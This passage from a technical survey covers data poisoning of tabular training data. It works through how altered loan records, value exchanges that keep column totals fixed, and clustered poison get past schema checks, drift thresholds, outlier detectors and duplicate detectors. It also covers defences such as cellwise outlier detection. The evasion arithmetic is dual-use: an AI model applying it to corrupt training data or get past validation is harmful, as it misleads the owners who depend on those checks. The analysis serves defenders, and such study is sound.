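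Platforms can also make templates harder to obtain. AUSH, Leg-UP and GOAT all require data on which user rated which items, and some review sites, such as Yelp, show this on public profile pages. Wu and colleagues recommend making users anonymous so that an attacker can't reconstruct anyone's history. Platforms could still publish average ratings. These are enough for an average attack, but the fake profiles it produces are easier to recognise.

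## Why schema and column checks pass altered records

A film platform can check little about a single rating except that it lies between one and five stars. A loan record has 20 fields with different formats and limits, so a lender can test much more before training, usually with validation software. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) points out that errors in the data can cancel out any gain from a better training algorithm. Accidents such as a broken export tend to show up in a column's statistics, but a few dozen altered records usually don't.

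### What the tools test

TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV), part of Google's TensorFlow software, first summarises each column's type, lowest and highest values, share of missing values and frequency of each category. It then compares the summary with a schema, which lists what the owner expects of each column. TensorFlow lists dozens of anomalies that TFDV can report, and six tests cover the ones that matter most for a table of loans.

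| Test | TFDV reports an anomaly if |
|---|---|
| Type | a column contains text where the schema expects numbers |
| Allowed values | too many values are not on the column's list |
| Range | the lowest or highest value lies outside the limits |
| Missing values | too few records have a value in the column |
| Size | the table has too many or too few records, or many more or fewer than before |
| Drift | a column's distribution has moved too far from an earlier version |

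Amazon's Deequ tool works from similar expectations. Users write constraints on their data, and Deequ turns them into automatic tests (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021, *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*). It can also suggest constraints from a profile of the data and derive thresholds from past quality measurements, according to *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*.

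Values copied from another genuine record, as in StingRay, pass the first four tests because they have already passed them in the same column. When the attacker changes the broker code on 38 loans to B, that code is already on the list, no field becomes empty and the table stays the same size.

TensorFlow's guide explains that TFDV can also test records one at a time. This doesn't help detect altered records, because the expectations for each field are the same.

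Schemas can also be looser than owners assume. TFDV can generate a schema from the data, as TensorFlow's tutorial does for taxi trips in Chicago. The generated schema lists the allowed payment types and taxi companies but sets no minimum or maximum for any number, so a fare of a million dollars would pass. The out-of-range triggers that Pleiter and colleagues tested would also pass, unless someone added limits by hand. The tutorial then allows up to 10% of the company values to be names that aren't on the list. With the same setting for broker codes, a table of 200,000 loans could contain 20,000 invented codes without an alert.

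Users are meant to review the schema that TensorFlow generates. This review matters even more if an attacker altered the table before the schema was generated, because the schema then includes the poisoned values as normal.

### The arithmetic of drift

For categories, TFDV measures drift by the largest change in any category's share:

distance = maximum over all codes c of | new share of c − old share of c |.

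Code B's share rises from 42 in 200,000 (0.021%) to 80 in 200,000 (0.040%), a distance of 0.00019, or 0.019 percentage points. TensorFlow's guide uses a threshold of 0.01, or one percentage point, and its example alert is for a difference of 4.4 points in the share of cash payments. The change in B is about one-fiftieth of the threshold.

The tutorial on taxi trips sets a stricter threshold of 0.001 for the company field. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* documents the same comparison for Google's database service and gives a default of 0.3. The table shows how many of the 200,000 loans an attacker could move to B under each threshold.

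| Threshold | Where it comes from | Loans the attacker can move to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Taxi tutorial | 200 |
| 0.01 | TensorFlow guide | 2,000 |
| 0.3 | Google Cloud default | 60,000 |

TensorFlow notes that finding the right threshold usually takes experiments and knowledge of the field. But no single threshold would suit all the brokers. The lender would have to set it below 0.00019 to detect the 38 loans. A broker with 10% of all loans would exceed that threshold in most batches, because its share typically differs by about 0.00095 between two batches of 200,000 by chance alone.

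A count per broker would be more useful because it would show B nearly doubling, from 42 loans to 80. Chance alone would typically make counts of about 42 differ by about nine between batches, so an increase of 38 stands out. But small brokers also grow for ordinary reasons, such as a new office or a successful advertisement. Someone would have to look into every such case, and B's growth would at first seem harmless.

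Numerical fields can be edited more heavily and still pass a column check. Suppose an attacker raises the income in 500 of 100,000 records (0.5%) by one standard deviation, a measure of spread. The average rises by 0.005 standard deviations. The standard error of that average (its typical chance variation) is 1/√100,000, or about 0.0032 standard deviations. The attack moves the average by about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone causes a deviation at least that large in about one batch in nine.

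In general, if the attacker shifts m of N records by δ standard deviations, the average moves by

m × δ / √N standard errors.

The same 500 edits would move the average by five standard errors in a table of 10,000 records, but by only half a standard error in a table of a million. The effect is also harder to see if the lender compares two batches rather than one batch and a known average, because both averages then vary by chance. With 100,000 records in each batch, 500 edits to one batch move the difference by only 1.1 standard errors.

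For numeric columns, TFDV compares histograms instead of averages. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If incomes follow a bell curve, the 500 edits produce a divergence of less than 0.00001, a thousandth of a 0.01 threshold. For small attacks, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the share of altered records, so halving the number of edits cuts it to about a quarter.

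### Changing a link without changing a column

A count per broker works against the attack on B only because the attack adds loans to B. An attacker with write access to B's own records can avoid this by exchanging values between records. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* describes attacks of this type and divides poisoning into levels according to what a defender would need to know about the clean data:

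- Level 0 changes the number of records, so the defender needs only the old total.
- Level 1 changes the distribution of one field, so the defender needs the old distribution of every column.
- Level 2 changes how two fields occur together but leaves both columns' distributions as they were, so the defender needs the joint distribution of every pair of fields.

The simplest level-2 attack involves two yes/no fields. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of records with the values (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The attacker changes them to

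a + ε, b − ε, c − ε, d + ε.

The share of records with a 0 in the first field is a + b before the attack and (a + ε) + (b − ε) afterwards, which is the same. The other totals also stay the same. In practice, the attacker takes one record with the values (0,1) and one with (1,0) and exchanges their first values, which produces (1,1) and (0,0). The study proves that this removes the link between the two fields completely when

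ε = bc − ad.

In the loan table, the first field could be "the broker is B" and the second could be the label "repaid". B has 40 defaulted loans and 2 repaid ones, and the formula gives an ε of 0.000095, or 19 loans in 200,000. The attacker therefore swaps the broker codes of 19 defaulted loans from B with those of 19 repaid loans from other brokers.

B now has 21 defaulted and 21 repaid loans, so its default rate is 50%, just as after the original attack. The attacker has again altered 38 records and no labels. But B still has 42 loans, every other broker has as many as before, and the drift distance is exactly 0 in every column.

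Exchanges also work with numbers. Suppose a borrower with an income of 20,000 has a loan of 30,000, and another with an income of 80,000 has a loan of 10,000. If the attacker exchanges the loan amounts, the larger income now goes with the larger loan, which strengthens the link between the two fields. Both columns still contain the same numbers, so their averages, ranges and histograms are identical. For n records with fields X and Y, exchanging the Y values of records i and j changes the covariance, a measure of how the two fields vary together, by

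(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)(Yⱼ − Yᵢ) / n.

The attacker can also preserve the links with other fields by swapping values only between records that match in those fields. For example, each of the 19 defaulted loans could be paired with a repaid loan from the same region and for the same purpose. Requiring more fields to match leaves fewer suitable pairs. This is the study's stated reason for not testing attacks on more than two features, but an attacker would still have many loans to choose from at a lender with 100,000 repaid loans.

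### What the experiments found

The study tested two image generators, Diffusion-GAN and DDPM-IP, with ten clean and ten poisoned models in each setting. The researchers trained both generators on photographs of faces, and also trained Diffusion-GAN on photographs of food. They strengthened the link between two features in the training images, then measured that link in the generated images. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link.

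| Features | Generator | Clean models | Poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.00 | 0.28 |

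All six changes were statistically significant. The frequency of each individual feature did not differ significantly between clean and poisoned models, as the theory predicts. In the study's tests of image quality, the poisoned Diffusion-GAN models scored significantly worse on faces than the clean ones, although the study describes the quality as nearly identical.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of altering a few records. None of the tests used tabular data, and the researchers replaced whole images instead of editing single features. For the pair "high cheekbones" and "male", they replaced 70,170 of 121,599 training images (58%). When they varied the share of the data under the attacker's control, the link changed significantly only above 10%. Of six attacks on Diffusion-GAN that tried to change links between average colours, only one had a significant effect.

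The exchange itself is simple arithmetic and works in any table, and a value as rare as code B takes only a few exchanges.

### The cost of checking every pair

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* estimates that, for N records with M fields, the work grows with N for a level-0 check, N × M for a level-1 check and N × M² for a level-2 check. A table with 20 fields has 190 pairs of fields, which a computer can check quickly, but Drebin's 545,333 features form about 149 billion pairs.

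False alarms are a more immediate problem for the lender. If each of the 20 fields has ten possible values, there are 200 counts for single columns but 19,000 for pairs. If the lender sets the alarm at three standard errors, about 50 of the 19,000 would trigger it by chance in every unaltered batch.

The lender could save work by calculating one correlation per pair of fields, but this would hide changes to rare values. Because B accounts for so few loans, the exchange only moves the correlation between "the broker is B" and "repaid" from −0.013 to 0. The change is clear in the default rate of B's own loans.

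TFDV can help by calculating statistics separately for each value of a field or each pair of values, according to TensorFlow's guide. For B, the share of repaid loans would jump from 5% to 50%, whether the attacker added 38 repaid loans or made 19 exchanges. In a group of 42 loans, a share of 5% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a 45-point increase would be hard to miss, but a one-point threshold would constantly set off alarms for small brokers. The lender also has to decide in advance which groups to examine, and an attacker who used employer or loan purpose instead of broker could escape a check of default rates by broker.

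*Associative Poisoning* proposes a more general defence, which calculates the mutual information of every pair of fields (how much one field reveals about the other) and flags the most extreme scores. The owner then breaks the suspicious links, for example by resampling the data or reversing the exchanges. *Associative Poisoning* acknowledges that genuine links may be stronger than malicious ones. In the loan table, income and loan size would probably get a high score, whereas the link between B and repayment scores only about 0.0001 before the attack and 0 afterwards, so the defence would be unlikely to flag it at either point.

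The defence also requires a column for each feature. Image collections often lack such columns; for example, nobody may have recorded whether each person is wearing lipstick. Tables have an advantage because the attacker can only link fields that the owner can also count.

### Rules between fields

Altered records are more likely to break rules that link several fields. Whang and colleagues list several types of these rules, which database designers have long used. In a functional dependency, one field determines another, as a postcode determines a region. Referential integrity requires a value to exist in another table. For example, every broker code must belong to a registered broker.

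Suppose B works in only one of 20 regions of equal size. If the attacker picked the 38 repaid loans at random, about 36 would come from other regions and break a rule that links brokers with regions. An attacker who knew the rule could still choose from about 5,000 repaid loans in the right region. The rule therefore mainly stops attackers who don't know about it, so keeping such rules secret may help.

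An attacker has less freedom to alter fields that are linked by exact arithmetic. The instalments of an interest-free loan, for example, must add up to its amount. But no such formula connects a broker code with the rest of the record.

TFDV is not well suited to such rules. According to TensorFlow's *Custom Data Validation*, users can write their own tests for one field or a pair of fields, but these run on summary statistics. A test could compare the average instalment with the average loan amount, but it couldn't find a loan whose instalments don't add up. The built-in tests that involve several fields mostly check whether linked lists have the same length or lack values. The lender would have to check individual records in the database or with a separate program.

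### Large changes, small tables and trusted copies

Column checks become more useful as the altered share of the table grows. If the lender had only 2,000 loans, including the 42 from B, moving 38 more to B would raise B's share from 2.1% to 4.0%. This would exceed a one-point threshold, but in a table this small, ordinary changes between batches would also exceed it more often.

Large attacks leave clear traces even in big tables. In *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tampered with three tables of 21,000 to 50,000 records and trained models on them to generate artificial records. Flipping 10% of the labels made the distance between the artificial and the real data almost five times as large on average. Models trained on the artificial records lost only 1% to 5% of their accuracy, so comparing distributions revealed the tampering much more clearly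 than testing accuracy did. But 10% of the lender's table would be 20,000 loans, about 500 times as many as the attack on B requires. Liu and colleagues also measured the generated data rather than running a validation tool on the tampered tables.

There is little direct evidence on how well validation tools handle deliberate poisoning. Whang and colleagues noted in their survey that data validation research did not cover robust training in depth, and treated defences against poisoning as a separate area. In a case study at a large technology company, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, judged their validation method by its precision, the share of alarms that are justified. It was on average 2.1 times as precise as an earlier method. Higher precision would also help against poisoning, because staff can investigate more of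 the alarms, but it does not measure how many altered records raise no alarm.

Tajalli and colleagues' test on Vertex AI comes closer. The service gave no warning, but the test covers only one automatic service and does not show how a carefully written schema with rules between fields would have performed.

Any tool's comparison is only as reliable as the data it uses as a reference. TFDV's drift check compares consecutive batches, such as one day's training data with the next. An attacker who moves three loans a month to B needs just over a year to move all 38, and each month's table differs only slightly from the one before. Deequ's thresholds could have the same weakness, since they are based on past measurements that may have been taken from poisoned data.

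A fixed copy from before the attacker had access would reveal the total change, provided the attacker can't edit the copy too. Liu and colleagues describe an organisation that receives artificial data but can't audit it, because for privacy reasons it isn't allowed to see the real data. A lender is better placed because it can keep old versions of its own table. Even then, column statistics from the trusted copy would not reveal the 19 exchanges. The lender would have to compare default rates by broker or the individual loans.

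## Why outlier and duplicate checks miss altered records

Outlier and duplicate checks compare whole records, so they can detect odd combinations of values that single-column statistics miss. An outlier check flags records that are too different from the rest, and a duplicate check flags records that are too similar to another. An altered record can pass both because it is ordinary in most fields and differs just enough from its base record not to count as a copy.

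### How far one changed field moves a record

A common outlier check measures how far each record lies from the centre of the table. To make the fields comparable, the defender first standardises them by subtracting the column's average from each value and dividing by the column's standard deviation. An average income becomes 0, and an income two standard deviations above average becomes 2. For a record with standardised values z₁ to z_d, the squared distance from the centre is

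D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d².

Suppose a table has 30 independent fields whose values follow bell curves, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. D² is then the sum of the 30 squared values, so it averages 30, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 30), or about 7.7. If the attacker changes one field from 0 to 2, D² rises by only 4, about half a standard deviation. A record that started at the average would move from 30 to 34, and 28% of genuine records have a D² at least that high.

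If the defender flags the most distant 1% of records, the limit is about 51. An attacker who alters only one field of the same record would have to move it from 0 to about 4.6 to exceed that limit. Only about one value in 200,000 on a bell curve lies that far from the average, so a range check on the column would probably find it anyway.

The effect of one change shrinks as the number of fields grows. If the attacker changes a field from 0 to Δ in a table with d fields, D² rises by

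Δ² / √(2d) standard deviations.

Outlier checks often use the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², which measures how far a record is from the average record. If the fields are independent and normally distributed, shifting one field by 2 standard deviations raises D² by 4 on average. That rise is 1.3 times the standard deviation of D² for records with five fields, 0.5 times with 30 and 0.13 times with 500, so the same change is harder to detect in records with more fields. Some changes make a record look more normal. For example, if the attacker replaces an income three standard deviations above the average with an average one, D² falls by 9.

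Categories are harder because there is no natural distance between two broker codes. If the defender gives each code its own zero-or-one column and leaves these columns unscaled, changing the broker from F to B gives a squared distance of 2 between the old and new records, as does any other change of broker.

If the defender standardises the columns, rare codes dominate the result. Broker B has 42 of the lender's 200,000 loans, so a 1 in B's column is about 69 standard deviations above the average and adds roughly 4,760 to D². The check would flag every loan from B, genuine or altered, and every loan from other small brokers. After the attacker moves 38 more loans to B, the code is less rare and adds only about 2,500, which makes B's genuine loans look less unusual too.

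### Fields that depend on each other

D² ignores the links between fields. The Mahalanobis distance, another standard measure, takes them into account. For two standardised fields with correlation ρ, its square is

M² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the fields are loan amount and monthly instalment, with a correlation of 0.95, and a loan is average in both. If the attacker raises the amount by two standard deviations and leaves the instalment alone, M² rises by 4 / (1 − 0.9025), or about 41. In a table of 30 fields, where the average M² is 30, this takes a record with average M² to 71. Only about one genuine record in 28,000 has an M² that high, so the check would probably flag the altered one.

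The result depends on how well the other fields predict the altered one. Let R² be the share of the altered field's variation that the other fields explain. If the original value equals their prediction, changing it by Δ adds Δ² / (1 − R²). The table shows this for Δ = 2.

| Share of the field's variation explained by other fields | Increase in squared distance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
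| 90% | 40 |
| 99% | 400 |

Altered records are hardest to detect when the changed field is only weakly related to the other fields. A broker code may be such a field if brokers serve similar customers. A borrower's age is harder to change unnoticed when the table also contains years in employment.

An attacker with write access to the linked field can change it too. If both the loan amount and the instalment move from 0 to 2, M² rises by 4.1 instead of 41.

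The Mahalanobis distance may also miss a rule such as "only business loans have a company number", because it uses correlations, which describe straight-line relationships. The defender has to estimate these correlations from a table that may already contain altered records, although a few dozen of them would hardly change the estimate for a common pair of fields.

Tajalli and colleagues note that there is no accepted measure of how noticeable a change to a table is. Image researchers have scores that approximate human vision, and text researchers can measure how natural a sentence sounds. For tables, Tajalli and colleagues suggest a score that combines how closely each field resembles its original value with how well the record preserves the relationships between fields. The second part would differ from table to table and might need a specialist, such as a doctor who knows how a patient's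 age relates to a particular measurement. Tajalli and colleagues leave designing the score to future work.

### Two detectors against CatBack

Tajalli and colleagues also tested two common outlier detectors on tables with 2% of the records poisoned by CatBack, the backdoor attack that adds the same shift to every poisoned record. One was an isolation forest, which Severi and colleagues had used on poisoned programs. The other was DBSCAN, which groups records in dense regions and treats a record as noise if few others lie within a set radius and it doesn't border on a dense region.

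| Dataset and detector | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes, isolation forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 (2%) |
| Incomes, DBSCAN | 94 of 520 (18%) | 14,204 of 25,528 (56%) |
| Forests, isolation forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 (2%) |
| Forests, DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 (23%) | 63,079 of 455,513 (14%) |

The isolation forest flagged exactly as many records as the attacker had poisoned, presumably because the researchers had set it to the true poisoning rate, but none of the records it flagged was poisoned. Picking 2% of the records at random would have found about 10 poisoned records in the income data and 186 in the forest data. The poisoned records must therefore have looked more ordinary than the average clean one. This fits CatBack's design, which favours changes that bring records closer to the most common value in each column.

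DBSCAN also flagged clean income records more often than poisoned ones. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed 56% of the clean records and raised the share of poison from 2% to 3.6%. A detector that flags so many clean records is unusable in any case, though a different radius might have given better results.

In the forest data, DBSCAN flagged poisoned records at a higher rate than clean ones, but only 3% of the records it flagged were poisoned. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.014 for this test, while its own counts yield 0.057, but both are very low.

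These results show that poisoned records can look more normal than genuine ones, but they are weaker evidence about records with only one or two altered fields. CatBack's shift can affect every field, and Tajalli and colleagues don't report how many it changed. They give figures for two of their five datasets and say that the others behaved similarly.

An isolation forest can detect altered records when the attacker's changes don't preserve the usual relationships between fields. In the malware tests, it caught the poisoned programs whose values the attacker had chosen one at a time.

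### When the attacker plans for the detector

CatBack's attacker kept the records ordinary in general, without preparing for a particular detector. An earlier study looked at attackers who do prepare. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, assumed that the defender removes the most suspicious 5% of each class before training. They considered five ways of choosing these records:

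- the distance from the centre of the record's class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres;
- the loss, or how badly a model trained on the whole table fits the record;
- the distance from the few main directions in which the data vary;
- the distance to the fifth-nearest record.

The attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean training set, or about 124 false emails for the Enron dataset of 4,137 emails. The spam filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five checks the defender used. On a set of film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%, compared with 23% under the older attack in *Certified Defenses*. Koh and colleagues also tried several other existing attacks, and none got past the checks.

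The attacker also places the false records close together. The nearest-neighbour check flags a record if its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. If six false records sit at almost the same remote spot, each has five close neighbours and passes the check, even if the nearest genuine record is far away. A group can also evade two of the other checks. It can create one of the main directions in which the data vary, and it has more influence on training than a single record, so the model fits its records more closely and their loss falls.

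A small share of false records hardly moves a class centre, so clustering them doesn't defeat the two checks based on these centres. To get past these checks, Koh and colleagues calculated the positions that would do the most damage within the permitted distance. In one version of the attack, the nearest-neighbour and main-direction checks didn't affect its success, but the limit on distance from the class centre was essential. Without it, an attacker could place points far enough away to change the model at will.

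Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned records need not weaken the attack. For logistic regression and support vector machines with two classes, two distinct points, one in each class, can have the same effect as any larger set of scattered points. The proof assumes that the check accepts a fixed region with no dents or holes. The attacker repeats the two points as often as necessary. If the defender deletes repeated records, the attacker can add a little random noise so that no two are identical.

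The attack raised the error rate for pictures of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but barely affected a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of knowledge, including the clean training data, the test data and the training method. All the models were linear, and the attacker aimed to increase errors in general, not to change one particular prediction.

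These false records also differ greatly from genuine records altered in a few fields. One version of the attack starts from genuine records with flipped labels but then optimises all their features, which can produce a list of word counts that no real email would have. Koh and colleagues accept this because they are concerned only with automatic checks, and they note that such a record could still look strange to a person.

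### Why altered records don't need to cluster

When a value is as rare as code B, 38 otherwise ordinary loans are enough to cancel the evidence of 40 defaults. Outlier checks are based on the idea, described by Koh and colleagues, that poison resembling clean data should have little effect, so an attacker has to put it somewhere unusual. This is plausible for attacks on overall accuracy, but it doesn't hold for a value this rare.

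Altered records can therefore stay among genuine ones. In the table with 30 independent fields, the squared distance between two random records averages 60. If the attacker moves one field of one record by 2, the average rises to 64, so the distance grows only from about 7.7 to 8.0. The record's nearest neighbours are closer, but the change adds at most 2 to their distances as well. If the attacker inserts the altered record and leaves the original in place, the original is exactly 2 away and may well be its nearest neighbour.

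The loss check considers the label as well as the fields. Take a repaid loan in the naive Bayes example whose other fields add up to −1, and suppose its original broker has a log ratio of 0. A model trained on the clean table gives this loan a 27% probability of default, which rises to 88% if the attacker changes the broker to B. The loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true label, then rises from 0.3 to 2.1, which makes the record look suspicious.

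But the defender usually trains the model on the poisoned table. In that model, B's log ratio is 0, so the probability of default is 27% again and the loss is back at 0.3. Together, the 38 altered loans have removed the evidence that would have made each of them stand out. Koh and colleagues similarly note that the poisoned records in their own attack need not have a high loss under the model trained on them.

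A model trained on an older, trusted table would avoid this problem, but it would also flag many genuine loans with unexpected outcomes, such as those repaid by borrowers with a poor record. If the lender removed the 5% of loans with the highest loss, it would discard 10,000 loans, at most 38 of them altered. The genuine loans with unexpected outcomes are often the ones a model could learn the most from.

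*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) covers attacks on models that predict numbers instead of categories. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a defence that limits how many predictions a given number of poisoned records can change, without having to find those records first.

### Exact and near duplicates

Duplicate checks have a better chance than outlier checks of catching an altered record that was inserted into a table, because the original is also there. Whether a check matches the two depends on how it compares records.

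The fastest way to find duplicates is hashing. A program turns the values of each record into a short code, which is always the same for identical records, and then looks for repeated codes. This takes little time even with millions of records. But changing a single value produces a completely different code, so an altered record no longer matches its base record. The lender also has to leave out any field unique to each record, such as the loan number, or the check will miss even a copy that differs only in that number.

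A near-duplicate check, also known as fuzzy matching, measures how much two records have in common. One measure is the Jaccard similarity, which treats each record as a set of entries such as "purpose: car" and "region: north":

similarity = entries that both records share / all distinct entries in the two records.

If two loans agree in 19 of 20 fields, they share 19 entries and each has one of its own, so their similarity is 19/21, or about 0.905. For records with d fields that differ in k of them, the similarity is (d − k) / (d + k). With two altered fields out of 20, it is 18/22 (0.82), and with five it is 15/25 (0.60). A lender that flags pairs above 0.9 would find an inserted loan with one altered field but miss a loan with two.

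Comparing every pair would be slow, since 200,000 loans form about 20 billion pairs. To find pairs that differ in only one field, the lender can hash each loan 20 times, leaving out a different field each time. Two loans that differ only in the omitted field will then have the same hash. This takes four million hashes, which an ordinary computer can handle. Finding pairs that differ in two fields takes 38 million, because there are 190 ways to choose which two fields to leave out.

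Near-duplicate checks don't help if the attacker overwrites the base records, as in the original example, because the altered loans then have no near-duplicates in the data. If the attacker had inserted 38 altered copies instead, a check would find 38 pairs. It could also reveal a pattern, because every pair would differ in the broker field and include one loan from B. StingRay's poison would form a less obvious pattern, because each record receives a different selection of the target's values.

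### Honest twins and the wrong deletion

Many near-duplicates are legitimate. A borrower may renew a loan on the same terms, so that only the date differs. A broker may resubmit a form after correcting a mistake. Two versions of an app can have almost identical features because most of the code stays the same between updates. A looser comparison will flag more of these legitimate pairs. They are also more common in tables with few fields or coarse values, such as age groups instead of dates of birth.

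The lender then has to decide what to do with each pair. Automatic deduplication keeps one record and deletes the other, often without checking which is genuine. A rule that keeps the latest version makes sense for corrected forms, but if an attacker has just inserted an altered copy, it deletes the genuine record and keeps the false one. If the rule keeps the oldest version, the genuine record survives, but the table loses honest corrections.

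Deduplication can also remove useful evidence. Genuine duplicates protected some of Alparslan's targets against false copies, and one target had 708 such duplicates. An exact duplicate check would reduce these to a single row, but if an attacker had inserted several mislabeled near copies, each slightly different, it would keep them all. The false records around that target could then outnumber the genuine ones, which had been in the large majority before the check.

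It is safer to have a person review suspicious pairs, or at least to keep both records until someone has compared them with their source. Checking 38 pairs this way is realistic, but checking several thousand is unlikely to be practical.

### Comparing each new case with the table

A defender can compare each new case with the table instead of comparing the table's rows with one another. Alparslan tested this check for tabular foundation models. The program looks for rows that match the new case in every field. This requires no model or threshold, but it has to run before every prediction because any case could be the target.

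In the experiments, the check found every copy the attacker had inserted, since all of them matched the target exactly. To measure false alarms, Alparslan ran it on clean data with up to 3,000 new cases per dataset. On average, 2% of the cases had an identical row in the table. The share was practically zero in 19 of the 30 datasets, but it was 9% in a dataset on spam, 19% in one on wine and 29% in one on mammography. An alarm is thus a reason to look at a prediction more closely, as Alparslan says, and does not prove an attack.

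Tables with many categories probably have more identical rows than these purely numerical ones, and the check would then raise more false alarms.

Reporting only cases whose duplicates have contradictory labels would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss most of the attacks. In the clean data, it would have cut the average false alarm rate from 2% to 1%, with practically all the remaining alarms in the mammography data. It would miss attacks because the new case has no label yet, and if its only duplicates are the attacker's copies, they all have the same wrong label.

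Some systems give a foundation model rows read directly from a table that staff continue to edit. An attacker could add a false copy of a record shortly before a prediction and delete it afterwards, so a weekly search for duplicates might miss it.

Alparslan points out that the check would miss a false row that merely resembles the target. A row that is close to the target only in the model's internal representation would be even harder to find. It is not yet known whether experts could recognise such rows, with or without a language model's help.

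A looser comparison would help against near copies of the target, but less against records built like StingRay's. Suppose a genuine loan agrees with the target applicant in 8 of 20 fields, and the attacker copies two more of the applicant's values into it. The altered loan agrees with the applicant in 10 fields, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. A threshold low enough to flag this loan would also flag any borrower who happened to share half of the applicant's values.

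## Finding altered fields and limiting their effect

An outlier check that scores whole records can miss one false value in a twenty-field loan record because the nineteen true values dilute its effect on the score. Statisticians have developed methods that check each value, or cell, in a table separately. They call a value that doesn't fit the rest of the table a cellwise outlier. Most of this research concerns measurement errors and typing mistakes rather than attacks, but an altered record also has a few wrong cells in an otherwise correct row.

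### Predicting each field from the others

The simplest approach looks for extreme values in one column at a time. This is fast, but *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) notes that it reliably finds only rather extreme cells because it ignores the links between columns. DetectDeviatingCells (DDC), which Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche (2016) describe in *Detecting Deviating Data Cells*, uses these links to predict what each cell should contain:

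1. DDC standardises each column in a way that a few extreme values can't distort. It then sets aside cells more than 2.576 standard deviations from the middle, which on a bell curve is 1% of the genuine values.
2. It calculates the correlation between every two columns and uses only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.
3. It predicts each cell from the linked columns in the same row, giving more weight to stronger correlations.
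4. It divides the gap between the actual and the predicted value by the typical gap in that column, and flags the cell if the result exceeds 2.576.

The owner can inspect the flagged cells, treat them as missing, or replace them with the predicted values. The rest of the record stays in the training data.

Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche tested DDC on 11 measurements of 297 cars from a television show's website. Both DDC and a check of each column on its own flagged a Peugeot's listed weight of 210 kg, which is clearly an error. Only DDC flagged a Corvette's engine size, which is not unusual in itself but large for a car with its other characteristics. That value may well be true, so a flag doesn't prove that anyone altered the cell.

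The size of the smallest change that DDC can detect depends on how well the other fields predict the altered one. If they explain a share R² of its variation, and the original value equalled its prediction, the change must exceed roughly

2.576 × √(1 − R²) standard deviations.

| Share of the field's variation explained by other fields | Smallest change that triggers a flag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 standard deviations |
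| 50% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.3 |

In the earlier example of 30 independent fields, an attacker could move one field of an average record by about 4.6 standard deviations before a check of the whole record flagged it. Checking each value separately lowers this limit to 2.6, even without any links between fields.

DDC can't always tell which cell is wrong. Suppose loan amount and monthly instalment have a correlation of 0.95, and an attacker raises the amount of an average loan by two standard deviations. The amount is now too high for the instalment and the instalment too low for the amount, and both gaps are about six times their typical size. Other fields linked to the amount, such as the value of the car that the loan paid for, could show which of the two is wrong. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche point out that extra columns help here, although they make many other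 statistical problems harder.

False alarms are a bigger problem for the lender. If DDC flags 1% of genuine cells in a table of four million, staff receive 40,000 alarms, spread over about 36,000 loans. An attack on a few dozen loans would add almost nothing to that number.

The method would also miss the 38 loans that the attacker moved to broker B, because it works only with numbers that take more than a few values, which excludes zero-or-one columns. The lender could instead train a model to predict the broker from the other 19 fields. But code B appears in so few loans that the model would give it a very low probability for almost every loan, including B's genuine ones. The model would help only if B's customers differed clearly from everyone else's, for example by all living in one region.

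### Why discarding whole records fails

If a share ε of all cells is wrong, at random positions in a table with d columns, the expected share of rows with at least one wrong cell is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ.

If 1% of cells are wrong, independently of one another, in a table with 100 columns, about 63% of rows (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) will contain at least one wrong cell. An owner who discarded every affected row would lose that share of the table, although 99% of its cells were correct. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) gives 97% for a table with 5% wrong cells and 70 columns.

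Methods that look for outlying rows need a majority of clean rows to establish what a normal row looks like. In the lender's table of 20 columns, errors in about 3.4% of the cells would be enough to affect half the rows. The 38 altered loans are far fewer than that, so the lender could discard them without harm if it could find them. This limit matters more when a table has many columns or an attacker can edit a large part of the data.

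By altering only one cell per row, an attacker can affect more rows than altering the same number of cells at random would. In a table with 20 columns, altering 5% of the cells in each column is enough to reach every row. Hubert and colleagues show how this affects estimates of the table's centre, the point formed by the averages of all columns. They use the breakdown value, the smallest share of altered data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far, and calculate that share within each column when individual cells are altered.

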